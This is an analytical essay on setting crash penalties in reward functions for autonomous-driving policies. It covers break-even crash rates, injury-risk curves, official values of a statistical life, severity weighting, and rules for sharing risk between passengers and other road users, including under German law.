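A policy trained with a reward like Tartu's need not drive dangerously, although this test implies that it would. The best-known example is from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple, which the Tartu researchers took as their model. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used it to train a policy on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. Each waypoint earned 1 point, and a collision lost the car up to 3 points plus a tenth of its speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is at most 4 points, the reward for four waypoints. Most waypoints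 were 20 to 200 metres apart, so the break-even distance is 0.08 to 0.8 km, though it would be longer for trips whose first waypoint lay across the map.

In a long test, the trained cars drove on average more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years, before they hit anything or left the road, which is millions of times the break-even distance.

The test was easier than real traffic, so the result cannot show that the policy is safer than a human driver. All 50 cars in each simulated world ran the same policy, with its weights set for cautious driving. Each car received the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it, with their sizes slightly overstated, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a human figure of 829,000 km, but that is the distance per crash on the whole road system. For a single car, the 2024 figure is 485,000 km.

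Still, the result refutes the idea that a trained car will crash about as often as its reward function allows. A risky manoeuvre raises the expected return only if the progress it gains is worth more than the added chance of a crash multiplied by everything the car loses in one. Most crashes gain the car nothing. A driver who fails to brake behind a stationary lorry does not arrive any sooner, so even a tiny penalty makes braking the better choice. Sisask and colleagues similarly explain that raising the penalty for hitting the road edge soon stopped making a difference because a car has little to gain by going there.

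The size of the penalty matters when driving more safely takes longer. Suppose a car on a 50 km/h street passes 100 metres of parked vans, any of which could hide a child. Slowing to 30 km/h adds 4.8 seconds. The Tartu training treats driving as an endless task, so the car loses the reward it would otherwise have earned in that time, about 0.24 points. The penalty for a collision at 50 km/h is 2.4 points. Counting only this explicit penalty, slowing down is worthwhile only if it prevents a crash in at least one pass in ten. With a penalty based on one crash per 485,000 km, it would be worthwhile if it prevented one crash in seven million passes.

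Gigaflow's cars rarely had to make such choices because they could see almost everything that mattered, but a car using cameras on a real street has to make them constantly. A small penalty that produced safe driving in the simulator might therefore produce dangerous driving on the street, even if the policy were equally skilled.

### What the break-even rate does not settle

A car that drives less than the break-even distance between crashes scores higher by staying parked. With the penalty of 485,000 points, a car that crashes every 1,000 km averages about −4,840 points per 10 km trip. A car that unsafe should stay parked, but the same incentive makes the full penalty hard to train with from the start, and designers may have to raise the penalty gradually.

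Above the minimum, the car's actual crash rate depends heavily on its skill, so a designer has to measure it. The Tartu and Gigaflow functions both break even at very short distances, yet Sisask and colleagues consider their own collision rates too high for real roads. In eight-second scenes from recorded Waymo traffic, their better policy collided in 2.2% of cases, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow's. Their policy had trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow's, and its network was a tenth of the size.

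A correct break-even rate does not guarantee sensible choices on the road either. For a 10 km trip that normally takes 20 minutes, one reward function might give 10 points however long the trip takes. Another might give 30 points and subtract one for every minute of driving. Both score a normal trip at 10 and parking at 0, so both need the same penalty of 485,000 points.

The two functions would still make cars drive very differently. If the function ignores time, no added risk is worth taking to arrive sooner, and the best policy might be to crawl the whole way. With a time penalty, saving a minute is worth an extra crash risk of up to 1 in 485,000, about the risk an average human driver runs in two minutes of ordinary driving. The break-even test doesn't reveal this difference because it compares a whole trip with no trip. To set the trade-off between speed and risk, a designer also needs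 a defensible penalty for travel time.

The penalty also determines how much a safety improvement is worth. Under this penalty, an average human driver would lose 10 points per trip to expected crashes, so halving the crash rate gains 5 points, half the value of the trip. A car that is already five times as safe loses only 2 points per trip, so halving its crash rate gains 1. If the extra caution lowers the score by more than that, a tenth of the trip's value, the policy that leaves the crash rate unchanged scores higher. Whether that policy is the right one depends on how much harm a crash really does.

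People's decisions to drive give only an upper limit on the cost they assign to a crash. They drive at today's crash rates, so to them a trip must be worth at least as much as the crash risk that comes with it. Suppose someone gains $5 from a 10 km trip, after paying for fuel, and faces a 1 in 48,500 chance of a crash. Their decision to go implies that they put the cost of a crash at no more than about $242,000. It might be far less, because they might still go if the roads were ten times as dangerous. If they would make the same trip for a gain of only $1, the limit falls to $48,500.

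Setting the break-even point at the present human crash rate therefore gives a penalty at least as large as the one drivers themselves seem to put on a crash. This is an advantage because it errs towards caution from the driver's point of view. But drivers tend to underestimate their own risk and do not bear all of the harm, so a penalty reflecting the full harm of a crash could be well above the limit their choices imply.

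## Weighting crashes by severity

A flat crash penalty is the same for a scraped bumper as for a death, and scrapes are far more common. By the National Safety Council's 2024 rates, human drivers have about 140 police-reported crashes that hurt nobody for every fatal one. Under a flat penalty, a policy that avoids one in 140 damage-only crashes gains as much as a policy that avoids every fatal crash. On surface streets, there are 500 to 1,100 crashes of any severity for each fatal one when Scanlon and colleagues' estimates of unreported crashes are included.

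Severity weights make some kinds of crash count more than others. To set them, a designer has to estimate what injuries each kind of crash is likely to cause and decide how much each injury should count.

### From impact speed to injury

Driving simulators record contact and speed, but they don't simulate injuries. Some reward functions use the simulator's damage figure, which Abouelazm and colleagues consider extremely difficult to calculate for a real crash. Speed is easier to measure, so several functions scale the penalty with it.

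The Tartu function does this linearly, and so does *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). The 2025 paper's penalty runs from 0.5 for a collision at a standstill to 1 at the car's top speed, so the gentlest bump gets half the penalty of the most violent crash. It also subtracts 1 for leaving the road at any speed. Hitting another vehicle at half the top speed loses only 0.75, so a car that could escape onto an empty verge scores higher by hitting the vehicle.

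In LeTS-Drive, the crowd-driving system from the audit, the crash penalty grows with the square of the speed, which makes physical sense because kinetic energy does too. Every collision also loses a fixed 500 points, however slow it is. Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, kept the formula for a later version with a top speed of 6 metres per second (22 km/h). A collision at that speed loses 36,500 points, about 24 times the penalty at 1 metre per second.

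The car's speed is still a poor guide to what happens to the people inside. A stationary car that a lorry hits from behind has a speed of zero. Crash investigators prefer the change of velocity, or delta-v, which is how much the impact changes a vehicle's velocity. If two vehicles stick together, conservation of momentum gives the delta-v of vehicle 1 as

Δv₁ = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × closing speed

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. When two equal cars meet at a closing speed of 50 km/h, each has a delta-v of 25 km/h. When a car meets a lorry ten times as heavy, the car's delta-v is about 45 km/h and the lorry's less than 5.

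Hans Joksch (1993) proposed a rule of thumb that a driver's risk of death is about (Δv/71)⁴, where Δv is the car's change in velocity during the crash, in miles per hour. Doubling Δv multiplies the risk by sixteen. The rule describes cars from the 1980s, and newer ones protect their occupants better, so the fourth-power relationship is more useful today than the exact risks it gives.

Delta-v measured on the car greatly understates the severity of a crash for a pedestrian. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h slows by only about 2.4 km/h, similar to a parking bump. For pedestrians, researchers use the impact speed instead.

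An injury risk function is a curve that turns such a measurement into the probability of an injury. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian fatality risk as a function of car impact speed*, fitted one to German crashes in which the front of a car struck an adult:

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

with v in km/h. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation, in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), used records of 422 American pedestrians and found higher risks. The table sets both curves beside the two kinds of speed penalty, with each penalty scaled to 1 at 37 km/h.

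| Impact speed | Risk of death, Tefft | Risk of death, Rosén and Sander | Tartu's linear penalty | LeTS-Drive's squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 km/h | 10% | 2.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 51 km/h | 25% | 9% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 68 km/h | 50% | 31% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 80 km/h | 75% | 57% | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 93 km/h | 90% | 81% | 1.8 | 6.3 |

Between 37 and 68 km/h, the risk of death rises fivefold on the American curve and more than elevenfold on the German one. The linear penalty rises by only 42%. The squared penalty rises more, but still less than the risk of death, so both formulas reward the car too little for braking before an impact it can't avoid.

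The two curves also differ by a factor of nearly three at 51 km/h, close to a common urban speed limit. The studies cover different countries, years and vehicles, and both have to correct for investigators hearing about severe crashes more often than mild ones. Risk also depends heavily on age. Tefft found that a 70-year-old struck at 25 miles per hour faces about the same risk as a 30-year-old struck at 35. A designer who can't tell which curve fits the local streets should probably use the higher one.

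### Comparing injuries with deaths

Doctors and crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). A person's maximum score, or MAIS, is the grade of their worst injury. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values each level as a fraction of a death, based on estimates of how much an injury reduces quality of life and for how long. The dollar figures below are these fractions multiplied by $14.2 million, the department's current value for a death.

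| MAIS level | Fraction of a death | Value | Injuries that equal one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $43,000 | 333 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 | 21 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |
| 6, unsurvivable | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 |

With these fractions, an injury curve becomes a penalty. The designer multiplies the probability of each outcome by its fraction and adds up the results. At about 50 km/h, Tefft's figures give a struck pedestrian a 50% risk of an injury at level 4 or above, including a 25% risk of death. The expected harm is then at least

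0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.266 = 0.32 deaths

At 37 km/h, where the two risks are 25% and 10%, it is at least 0.14. Both sums leave out lesser injuries and treat every surviving victim's injury as level 4, so the true figures are somewhat higher. The function subtracts the average harm of a collision at that speed, so the simulator doesn't have to model whether a particular virtual pedestrian dies.

Police officers use a different scale. At the roadside, without a medical examination, they classify people as killed, seriously injured, less seriously injured, possibly injured or unhurt. Most crash rates use these police categories, while the fractions above use the medical ones, so combining them requires a conversion. An error in that conversion can greatly change an injury's weight, since moving it from minor to moderate multiplies the weight by sixteen.

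### Money as the common unit

The fractions compare injuries with deaths, but a reward function also has to compare deaths with trips. Government agencies have done this for decades to decide which roads and safety rules are worth paying for. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people will pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying, the value is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation stresses that this is the value of reducing risks, not of life as such.

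The figure comes mainly from wage data. Economists compare the pay of riskier and safer jobs, try to adjust for other differences between them, and calculate how much extra pay workers get for each added unit of risk. For its 2013 guidance, the department averaged nine such studies, whose estimates ran from about $7 million to $13 million in 2012 prices. It left out two others, with estimates of $22 million and $36 million, because it found them implausibly high.

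Since then it has raised the average each year for inflation and real income. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, gives $14.2 million in 2025 prices, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Analysts following the 2016 guidance had to repeat their calculations with a low and a high value. Scaled to today's figure, these would be about $8 million and $20 million, a wide range given that a car's reward function would use a value specified to three digits.

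Knox and colleagues propose expressing the whole reward function in a currency. The reward for each trip would be the change in expected net profit across everyone it affects, with outcomes that have no market price valued at what people would pay for them. Fuel, delay, repairs and injuries could then be added together without hand-tuned weights. Researchers already use money as the reward in tasks such as stock trading and tax collection, but they knew of no one who had optimised a self-driving car this way. Knox and colleagues found the conversion easier than they had expected, and gave the value of a statistical life as their example.

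Travel time also has an official price. The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses $21.80 per person-hour and 1.52 people per vehicle, so a second of a car's time is worth about 0.9 cents. This supplies the time penalty that the break-even test could not. In the earlier example of 100 metres of parked vans, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h adds 4.8 seconds, a delay worth 4.4 cents. Hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h does at least $4.3 million of harm, based on Tefft's curve and the matching 2024 value of $13.7 million per death. Slowing down is worthwhile if it prevents one such collision in about 100 million passes. Under the flat penalty of 485,000 points, it had to prevent one collision in seven million passes.

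Official price lists need careful reading, however. A table in the US Department of Transportation's guidance for grant applicants (2024) gives only the external part of the safety cost, which excludes what road users bear themselves. The guidance cites an estimate that 10% of crash costs for cars and other light vehicles are external, so a designer who copied the table's figure would leave out nine tenths of the harm. The lists also change with politics. In 2025 the department stopped recommending a value for carbon dioxide emissions, so a reward function that relied on its list would now assign them no cost.

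The main source for the total cost of crashes is NHTSA's *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* (2023). It estimates the economic cost of US crashes in 2019 at $340 billion, including medical care, lost work, property damage and congestion. Adding lost quality of life brings the total to about $1.37 trillion. Americans drove 3.26 trillion miles that year, so this total works out to roughly 26 cents per kilometre, or 34 cents if adjusted for the rise in the value of a statistical life since then.

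### Objections to pricing life

Many people find it offensive to put a price on a death, and some of their reasons are good. Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, and can be replaced by something of equal value, from persons, who have dignity and cannot be replaced. On this view, putting any price on a death is a category error.

Another objection, which Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling make in *Priceless* (2004), is that governments cannot use studies of wages and risk to determine what lives are worth. A roofer who takes a dangerous job is at least paid for the danger and may have had some choice, while a pedestrian endangered by a passing car is not paid and has not consented. What people will pay for safety also depends on how much money they have, so a value calculated person by person would make it cheaper to endanger the poor. The US Department of Transportation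 avoids this within the country by using one value for everybody, regardless of age or income.

The public can also react angrily to a calculation that weighs deaths against money. In 1973 Ford engineers prepared one for federal regulators about a fix for fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The fix would cost $11 a vehicle, or $137 million in total, and would prevent $49.5 million of harm, with each death valued at about $200,000. The value for a death came from NHTSA, and the memo covered rollovers in cars and light trucks generally. But when *Mother Jones* published it in 1977 in an article on fires in the Ford Pinto, it became a lasting symbol of corporate callousness. A carmaker that writes a dollar value for a death into its software should expect lawyers to cite it in court.

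Any finite crash penalty, even one expressed in points, implies a price in money once a kilometre of travel is given a monetary value. The Tartu function at its strictest subtracts 2 points for a collision at 36 km/h and awards 5 points per kilometre. If a kilometre is worth 50 cents to the passenger, the function prices that collision at 20 cents. A designer who never calculates the price can set one this low without noticing. An infinite penalty would avoid setting a price, but then no trip would be worth taking, because every trip carries some risk.

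This reply shows that a designer can't avoid pricing harm by not mentioning money, but it doesn't show that $14.2 million is the right price or that a price should settle every case. According to the 2016 guidance, the value stops being constant when risks become large. Hardly anyone would accept $14.2 million for certain death. The figure suits a choice between two speeds on an empty-looking street, where the risk is tiny either way. It is of very little use when a car is about to hit a particular person, and some designers would give strict priority to avoiding serious harm there.

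### Joining severity to crash rates

The break-even method extends easily to several kinds of crash. Let λ_s be the human rate of crashes of severity s per kilometre, w_s the severity weight and r the reward per kilometre. Set each penalty to k × w_s, where k is one scaling factor for the whole function. An average human driver then loses k × Σ λ_s w_s points per kilometre to crashes. Setting this equal to r gives

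k = r / Σ λ_s w_s

If there is only one kind of crash and its weight is 1, this formula reduces to the earlier one. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the penalties, because k shrinks by the same factor.

The worked example uses surface-street crash rates from Scanlon and colleagues, which cover all four of its severity classes. Each of their categories includes the more severe ones, so the example separates them by subtraction. Subtracting the 1.21 injury crashes per million miles from the 4.10 police-reported crashes, for instance, leaves 2.89 with damage only. The weights are fractions of a death. The damage-only weight is based on an assumed $10,000 per crash, and the lesser-injury weight on an assumed mix of nine minor injuries to one moderate. The example also assumes that each injury crash hurts one person, and it sets r to one point per kilometre.

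| Worst outcome | Human rate per million miles | Share of crashes | Weight | Penalty in points | Share of expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage only | 2.89 | 70% | 0.0007 | 30,000 | 5% |
| Minor or moderate injury | 1.10 | 27% | 0.0074 | 315,000 | 22% |
| Serious injury | 0.092 | 2.2% | 0.105 | 4.5 million | 26% |
| Death | 0.018 | 0.4% | 1 | 42.5 million | 48% |

The weighted rates add up to 0.0378 deaths or their equivalent per million miles, or one per 42.5 million kilometres, so k is 42.5 million points. Fatal crashes are 0.4% of all crashes but account for almost half of the expected penalty, while damage-only crashes are 70% of crashes and account for 5% of the penalty.

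Suppose a car halves the human rate of damage-only crashes but doubles the rates of serious and fatal ones. With a flat penalty set to break even at 4.10 crashes per million miles, its expected penalty is a third lower than a human driver's, so it looks like a clear improvement. With the weights in the table, its expected penalty is 70% higher than a human driver's, and it scores below a parked car.

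To compare these penalties with official costs, the designer must put a dollar value on r. If a 10 km trip is worth $5 to the person making it, after subtracting the cost of fuel and the value of their time, a kilometre is worth 50 cents and the penalty for a death is $21.3 million, or 1.5 times the official cost of $14.2 million. The other three penalties exceed their official costs by the same proportion, because the weights come from those costs. The penalty for an average police-reported crash would be $196,000, compared with an official cost of $131,000.

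If the trip is worth $1, the implied value of a death falls to $4.3 million, well below the low end of the department's range. The two methods agree when a kilometre is worth 33 cents, which is also the official cost per kilometre of the harm an average human driver is involved in. NHTSA's national total gave 34 cents. The match is partly luck, since that total includes freeways and unreported crashes and counts each crash only once, but it suggests the weights are about the right size.

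The break-even formula ensures that a car that does more weighted harm per kilometre than human drivers never scores higher than it would by staying parked. Using official costs keeps the function from undervaluing the harm when trips are worth little. A cautious designer can calculate both penalties and use the larger one.

### Where severity weights go wrong

Adding up harms lets enough small ones outweigh a death. In the table, about 1,400 damage-only crashes equal one fatal crash. A car will face this trade-off in probabilities, though never as that exact choice. Suppose a shape in the road is almost certainly a bag, but there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that it is a child whom the car would kill. A van is following so closely that braking hard will certainly cause a damage-only crash. The function scores driving on above braking, but most drivers would surely brake and accept a dented bumper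 to remove the risk to a child. Such cases are a reason to test the weights on concrete choices before relying on them, and to raise the weight of a death if the answers look wrong.

It is easy to count the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues describe a function with separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, both of which include the damage to the car. They suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people, harm to other property and repairs, then dropping the repairs. The official injury fractions apply once to each injured person, at the level of the worst injury, so a victim with a broken leg and a cut hand should be counted only once. Penalties for near misses can also double count harm. *Balancing Progress and Safety* has a risk term that penalizes the car for coming too close, on top of the penalty for a collision. The risk term may well help training, but the collision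 penalty already covers the danger, so under Knox's rule about hints the risk term belongs in a separate function.

The rates above count crashed vehicles, so a crash between two cars appears in both cars' records, and each car loses points for all of the harm. This is the right penalty for shaping either car's behaviour, since the crash would not have happened if either car had stayed off the road. But a fleet operator who adds up the penalties of many cars to estimate the harm they do would count every crash between two of its own cars twice.

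The fatal crash rate matters most in the formula and is the hardest to measure locally. A city whose residents drive 500 million miles a year would have about nine vehicles in fatal crashes in an average year, but chance could easily make it five or thirteen. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes how insurers' standard remedy for sparse data works for robotaxis. The estimate for a city is a weighted average of its own rate and the average across all cities, and its own rate gets more weight as its data accumulate. In a data set of 648 Waymo crashes of all kinds, the weight on a city's own record was only 0.12 to 0.46. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so the estimate of a local human rate should usually stay close to the national rate.

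Overestimating the human rate of fatal crashes also makes the penalties too low. If the designer doubles that rate in the table, k and the penalty for every kind of crash fall by a third. Under the formula, the car can therefore drive more dangerously wherever people do. Official costs don't have this flaw, because the value of preventing a death is the same on a deadly road as on a safe one. This is another reason to treat official costs as a minimum.

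Speed multipliers are flawed when they ignore what the car hits. A pedestrian struck at 51 km/h has a 9% to 25% chance of dying, depending on the injury curve used. If the car instead hits a stationary car of the same mass, each car's delta-v is about 25 km/h, and by Joksch's rule each driver has about a 0.25% chance of dying. The pedestrian's risk is 35 to 100 times as high, but the LeTS-Drive penalty is the same for a pedestrian, a bus and a lamp post. Using a separate injury curve for each kind of road user corrects this without valuing some people more than others, since the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is larger only because the harm is greater.

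## Weighing harm to passengers against harm to other road users

A car that moves half a metre over to give a cyclist more room makes the cyclist safer, but if a lorry is coming the other way, it makes its own passengers less safe. Severity weights give each possible injury a number but don't determine how to trade one person's risk against another's. The penalties in the previous section make that trade implicitly by adding up the harm to everybody, so the car favours whichever path has the lowest total, even if one person bears nearly all of the harm.

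### A separate risk for each road user

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that works out who bears the risk before it chooses a path. It generates many candidate paths, while a neural network predicts where the other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is. For every path, the planner then calculates

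risk to a road user = probability of a collision × harm to that road user

Harm is the probability of a serious injury or worse, and it excludes property damage. The researchers calculate it from two injury curves that they fitted to US crash records, one for people in vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. The curves use each side's own change of velocity, so the same collision counts as far more harmful to a cyclist than to the people in the car.

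The probability of a collision varies along the path, and the risks at successive moments are not independent, so the planner uses the highest value on the path. Each path then has one number per road user, and the designer has to decide how to combine these numbers.

### Rules for combining the risks

The lowest-total rule picks the path with the smallest sum. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the sum by the number of road users so that scores are comparable between busy and empty streets.

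An equal-shares rule instead minimises the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. On its own this is a poor rule, because it ranks risks of 5 and 5 above risks of 5 and 1, even though nobody is safer under the first. It makes sense only alongside a rule that rewards lower risk.

Protection of the worst-off comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who have least. In the planner, this rule minimises the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It is poorly suited to choosing a lane position, because moving sideways changes the chance of a collision much more than the harm a collision would cause. A more useful version, applied in the example below, minimises the highest individual risk, which accounts for probability as well as harm.

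The last rule caps risk at what Geisslinger and colleagues call the maximum acceptable risk. The planner rejects any path that exceeds the cap as long as one within it exists. If none does, it ignores comfort and progress and scores the remaining paths on risk alone. The researchers don't set a value for the cap, but they suggest the risk in today's human-driven traffic as a first indication. The cap applies to each manoeuvre separately, so a cyclist overtaken by 200 cars on the way to work could bear the permitted risk 200 times.

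### Passing a cyclist with a lorry coming

Suppose a car with one person aboard overtakes a cyclist at 50 km/h on a narrow road while a lorry approaches in the other lane. The car can choose among four positions. The collision figures in the table are invented. Harm is measured in fractions of a death, as in the severity weights. Hitting the bicycle causes a harm of 0.3 to the cyclist, and hitting the lorry causes a harm of 0.5 to the passenger. The example leaves out the lorry driver's risk because it is small.

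| Gap to cyclist | Gap to lorry | Collisions with cyclist, per billion passes | Collisions with lorry, per billion passes | Cyclist's risk | Passenger's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 1.6 m | 45 | 1 | 13.5 | 0.5 | 14.0 |
| 1.0 m | 1.3 m | 28 | 2 | 8.4 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| 1.3 m | 1.0 m | 20 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |
| 1.6 m | 0.7 m | 16 | 20 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 14.8 |

Under the lowest-total rule, the car passes the cyclist at 1.0 metre. Under both the worst-off rule and the equal-shares rule, it passes at 1.3 metres, where the highest individual risk is 6.0. A car that protected only its passenger would pass at 0.7 metres. Moving from 1.0 to 1.3 metres reduces the cyclist's risk by 2.4 units and increases the passenger's by 3. This raises the total risk but lowers the highest individual risk, because the cyclist was bearing most of the risk at 1.0 metre.

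The number of people aboard matters too. If the vehicle were a minibus carrying twelve people, each facing the same risk as the passenger, the lowest-total rule would also choose 0.7 metres, putting the cyclist in more danger because the minibus was full. The worst-off rule would still choose 1.3 metres. Geisslinger and colleagues add up risk by road user rather than by person, which avoids this result but counts a family of four in a car as one road user.

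With a cap of 5 units per person, the car would reject all four positions and stay behind the cyclist until the lorry had gone. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their cap with a similar case. The lowest-total rule should also make the car wait here, provided waiting is one of the options. At the official $14.2 million per death, 9.4 units of risk cost about 13 cents, as much as a delay of roughly 15 seconds, and the lorry will pass sooner than that. Many other apparent conflicts between passengers and cyclists also disappear if the car slows down.

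### What the rules did in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the rules equal weight and compared the result with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users.

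The estimated risk to the car itself was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while the estimated risk to others was much lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The crash results are weaker evidence of a benefit, because there were few crashes and the total harm to people outside the car was similar with both planners. The clear improvement is therefore in the planner's own estimate of risk, which it was built to reduce.

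Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, cite Kirchmair and Paulo's earlier criticism that some of these principles can directly oppose each other. They add that Geisslinger's planner calculates risk only from the car's point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its own path may be certain, but the other driver doesn't know that path and could swerve into the car. They also complain that the planner ignores differences in severity between the two sides. This criticism seems unfair, since the planner's harm formula depends on both masses.

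Their own planner estimates each risk twice, once with the car's uncertainty about the other road user and once with the other road user's uncertainty about the car. It can then minimise an egoistic cost (the risk to the car), an altruistic cost (the risk to everyone else) or a collective cost (the average of the two). The egoistic and altruistic costs are both sums divided by the same number of road users, so minimising the collective cost is the same as applying the lowest-total rule with equal weights.

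The tests covered 683 scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 where lanes merge and 65 from recorded traffic on a US highway. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective one cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Those percentages have different baselines and can't simply be subtracted, but total risk under the collective setting was equal or lower in every comparison. The altruistic setting did worst overall because it put the car in so much danger.

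The collective car made only slightly less progress than the egoistic one, covering 51.7 to 52.0 metres on average at the T-junction, compared with 52.3. In one example, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car let that vehicle pass first. In another, the collective car merged into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a wider gap when they couldn't.

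The risks in these results are also the planner's own estimates. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty about other drivers by hand at three levels, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. They based severity on kinetic energy instead of injuries. The other traffic did not react to the car in either their simulations or Geisslinger's.

A penalty after each crash, scaled by the harm, trains a policy to follow the lowest-total rule, because the expected return averages over crashes. The equal-shares and worst-off rules depend on the risk each person faced beforehand, including on trips without a crash, so training a policy to follow either one requires estimating everyone's risk at each step.

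Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, did this with the lowest-total, equal-shares and worst-off rules from Geisslinger's planner. They trained a policy called EthicAR on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, with a limit on the combined risk score, and tested it on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risk was:

| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
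| All road users' risk counts | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Only the car's risk counts | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| No risk score | 0.082 | 0.398 |

Counting everyone's risk made the car safer too, and even a policy that counted only the car's own risk was much safer for others than one with no risk score. This is plausible, since a collision usually endangers both sides. But the results varied widely between scenarios, and under the loosest limit the car's risk was lower when the policy counted only that risk (0.025 against 0.031). With a simpler version of the network under the strictest limit, counting everyone's risk left other people worse off than counting only the car's.

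In one test scenario, similar to the overtaking example, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, while the policy with no risk score tried to overtake with an uncomfortably small gap.

### Extra weight for pedestrians and cyclists

Some designers give collisions with pedestrians and cyclists extra weight because they have little protection from the impact. Whether designers should do this depends on what the reward function already includes.

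Suppose a parked car replaces the lorry, with the same collision figures, and scraping it does the passenger harm of only 0.01. Total risk is now lowest at the widest gap, 1.6 metres. A function with no injury model counts every collision alike, so it would choose 1.3 metres, where there are 28 collisions per billion passes rather than the 36 at 1.6 metres, although more of them involve the cyclist. Giving the cyclist extra weight corrects the error only if the weight is greater than 3.

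Li and Okhrin's reward subtracts 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, whatever the speed. That 1.5-fold difference is too small to change the choice here, and it is far smaller than the 35- to 100-fold difference between a pedestrian's and a driver's risk of death in the injury curves.

With the lorry back and the injury model in use, the same weight of 1.5 raises total risk from 9.4 to 10.0, because the lowest-total rule now chooses 1.3 metres instead of 1.0. The cyclist's risk of 8.4 already reflects how easily a car injures a cyclist, so the extra weight counts that vulnerability twice. In this case the car's passenger is more vulnerable than the cyclist, because a lorry does more harm to a car's passenger than the car does to a cyclist.

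EthicAR combines both methods, with the flat penalties of 10 and 15 in its reward and Geisslinger's harm formula in a separate risk score. Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in that score and suggest that anyone who wants stronger protection for pedestrians and cyclists add weights. If the only reason for the weights is that these road users are easily hurt, the formula already accounts for that.

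There are other reasons to favour cyclists, however. The cyclist gains nothing from the car's trip, and a bicycle endangers other road users much less than a car does. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore discount the risk to motor vehicles slightly, by an amount that depends on their mass. In the lorry example, a discount of more than 20% on the passenger's risk would also move the car to 1.3 metres. The discount is a judgement about who creates the danger, and a designer should keep it as a separate number. Otherwise, someone who later improves the injury model won't know how much of the weight to remove.

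Geisslinger and colleagues' planner can also discount the risk to people who break traffic rules, though never to zero. One aim is to discourage pedestrians from stepping into the road on the assumption that the car will stop. But the discount would also apply to a child who chases a ball into the road. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a careless pedestrian differs from one running for their life, and that a planner has limited information for telling them apart. They did not use the discount in their tests, and car designers would do well to omit it too.

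### Age and other personal features in German law

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which called for a positive balance of risks, also wrote rules for unavoidable accidents in its 2017 report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving*. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge says that a car that must hit either a child or an older person should not decide by such characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

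Germany wrote the ban into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weight their lives by personal characteristics. The bill's official explanation gives the same examples as the commission. Under the current Act, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz (the justice ministry), a vehicle without the required equipment does not count as having an autonomous driving function.

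Separate injury curves for cyclists and car passengers appear lawful, because riding a bicycle is not a personal feature like those in these examples. The commission wants cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

Age is harder to handle because older pedestrians die at lower impact speeds. Including age would make an injury curve more accurate, but in a forced choice between two people it would steer the car towards the younger one. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age and gender out of their harm model, which is the safer design under German law. The law's ban on using these traits applies to unavoidable danger to life, so it probably does not stop a car from slowing down near a school or a care home.

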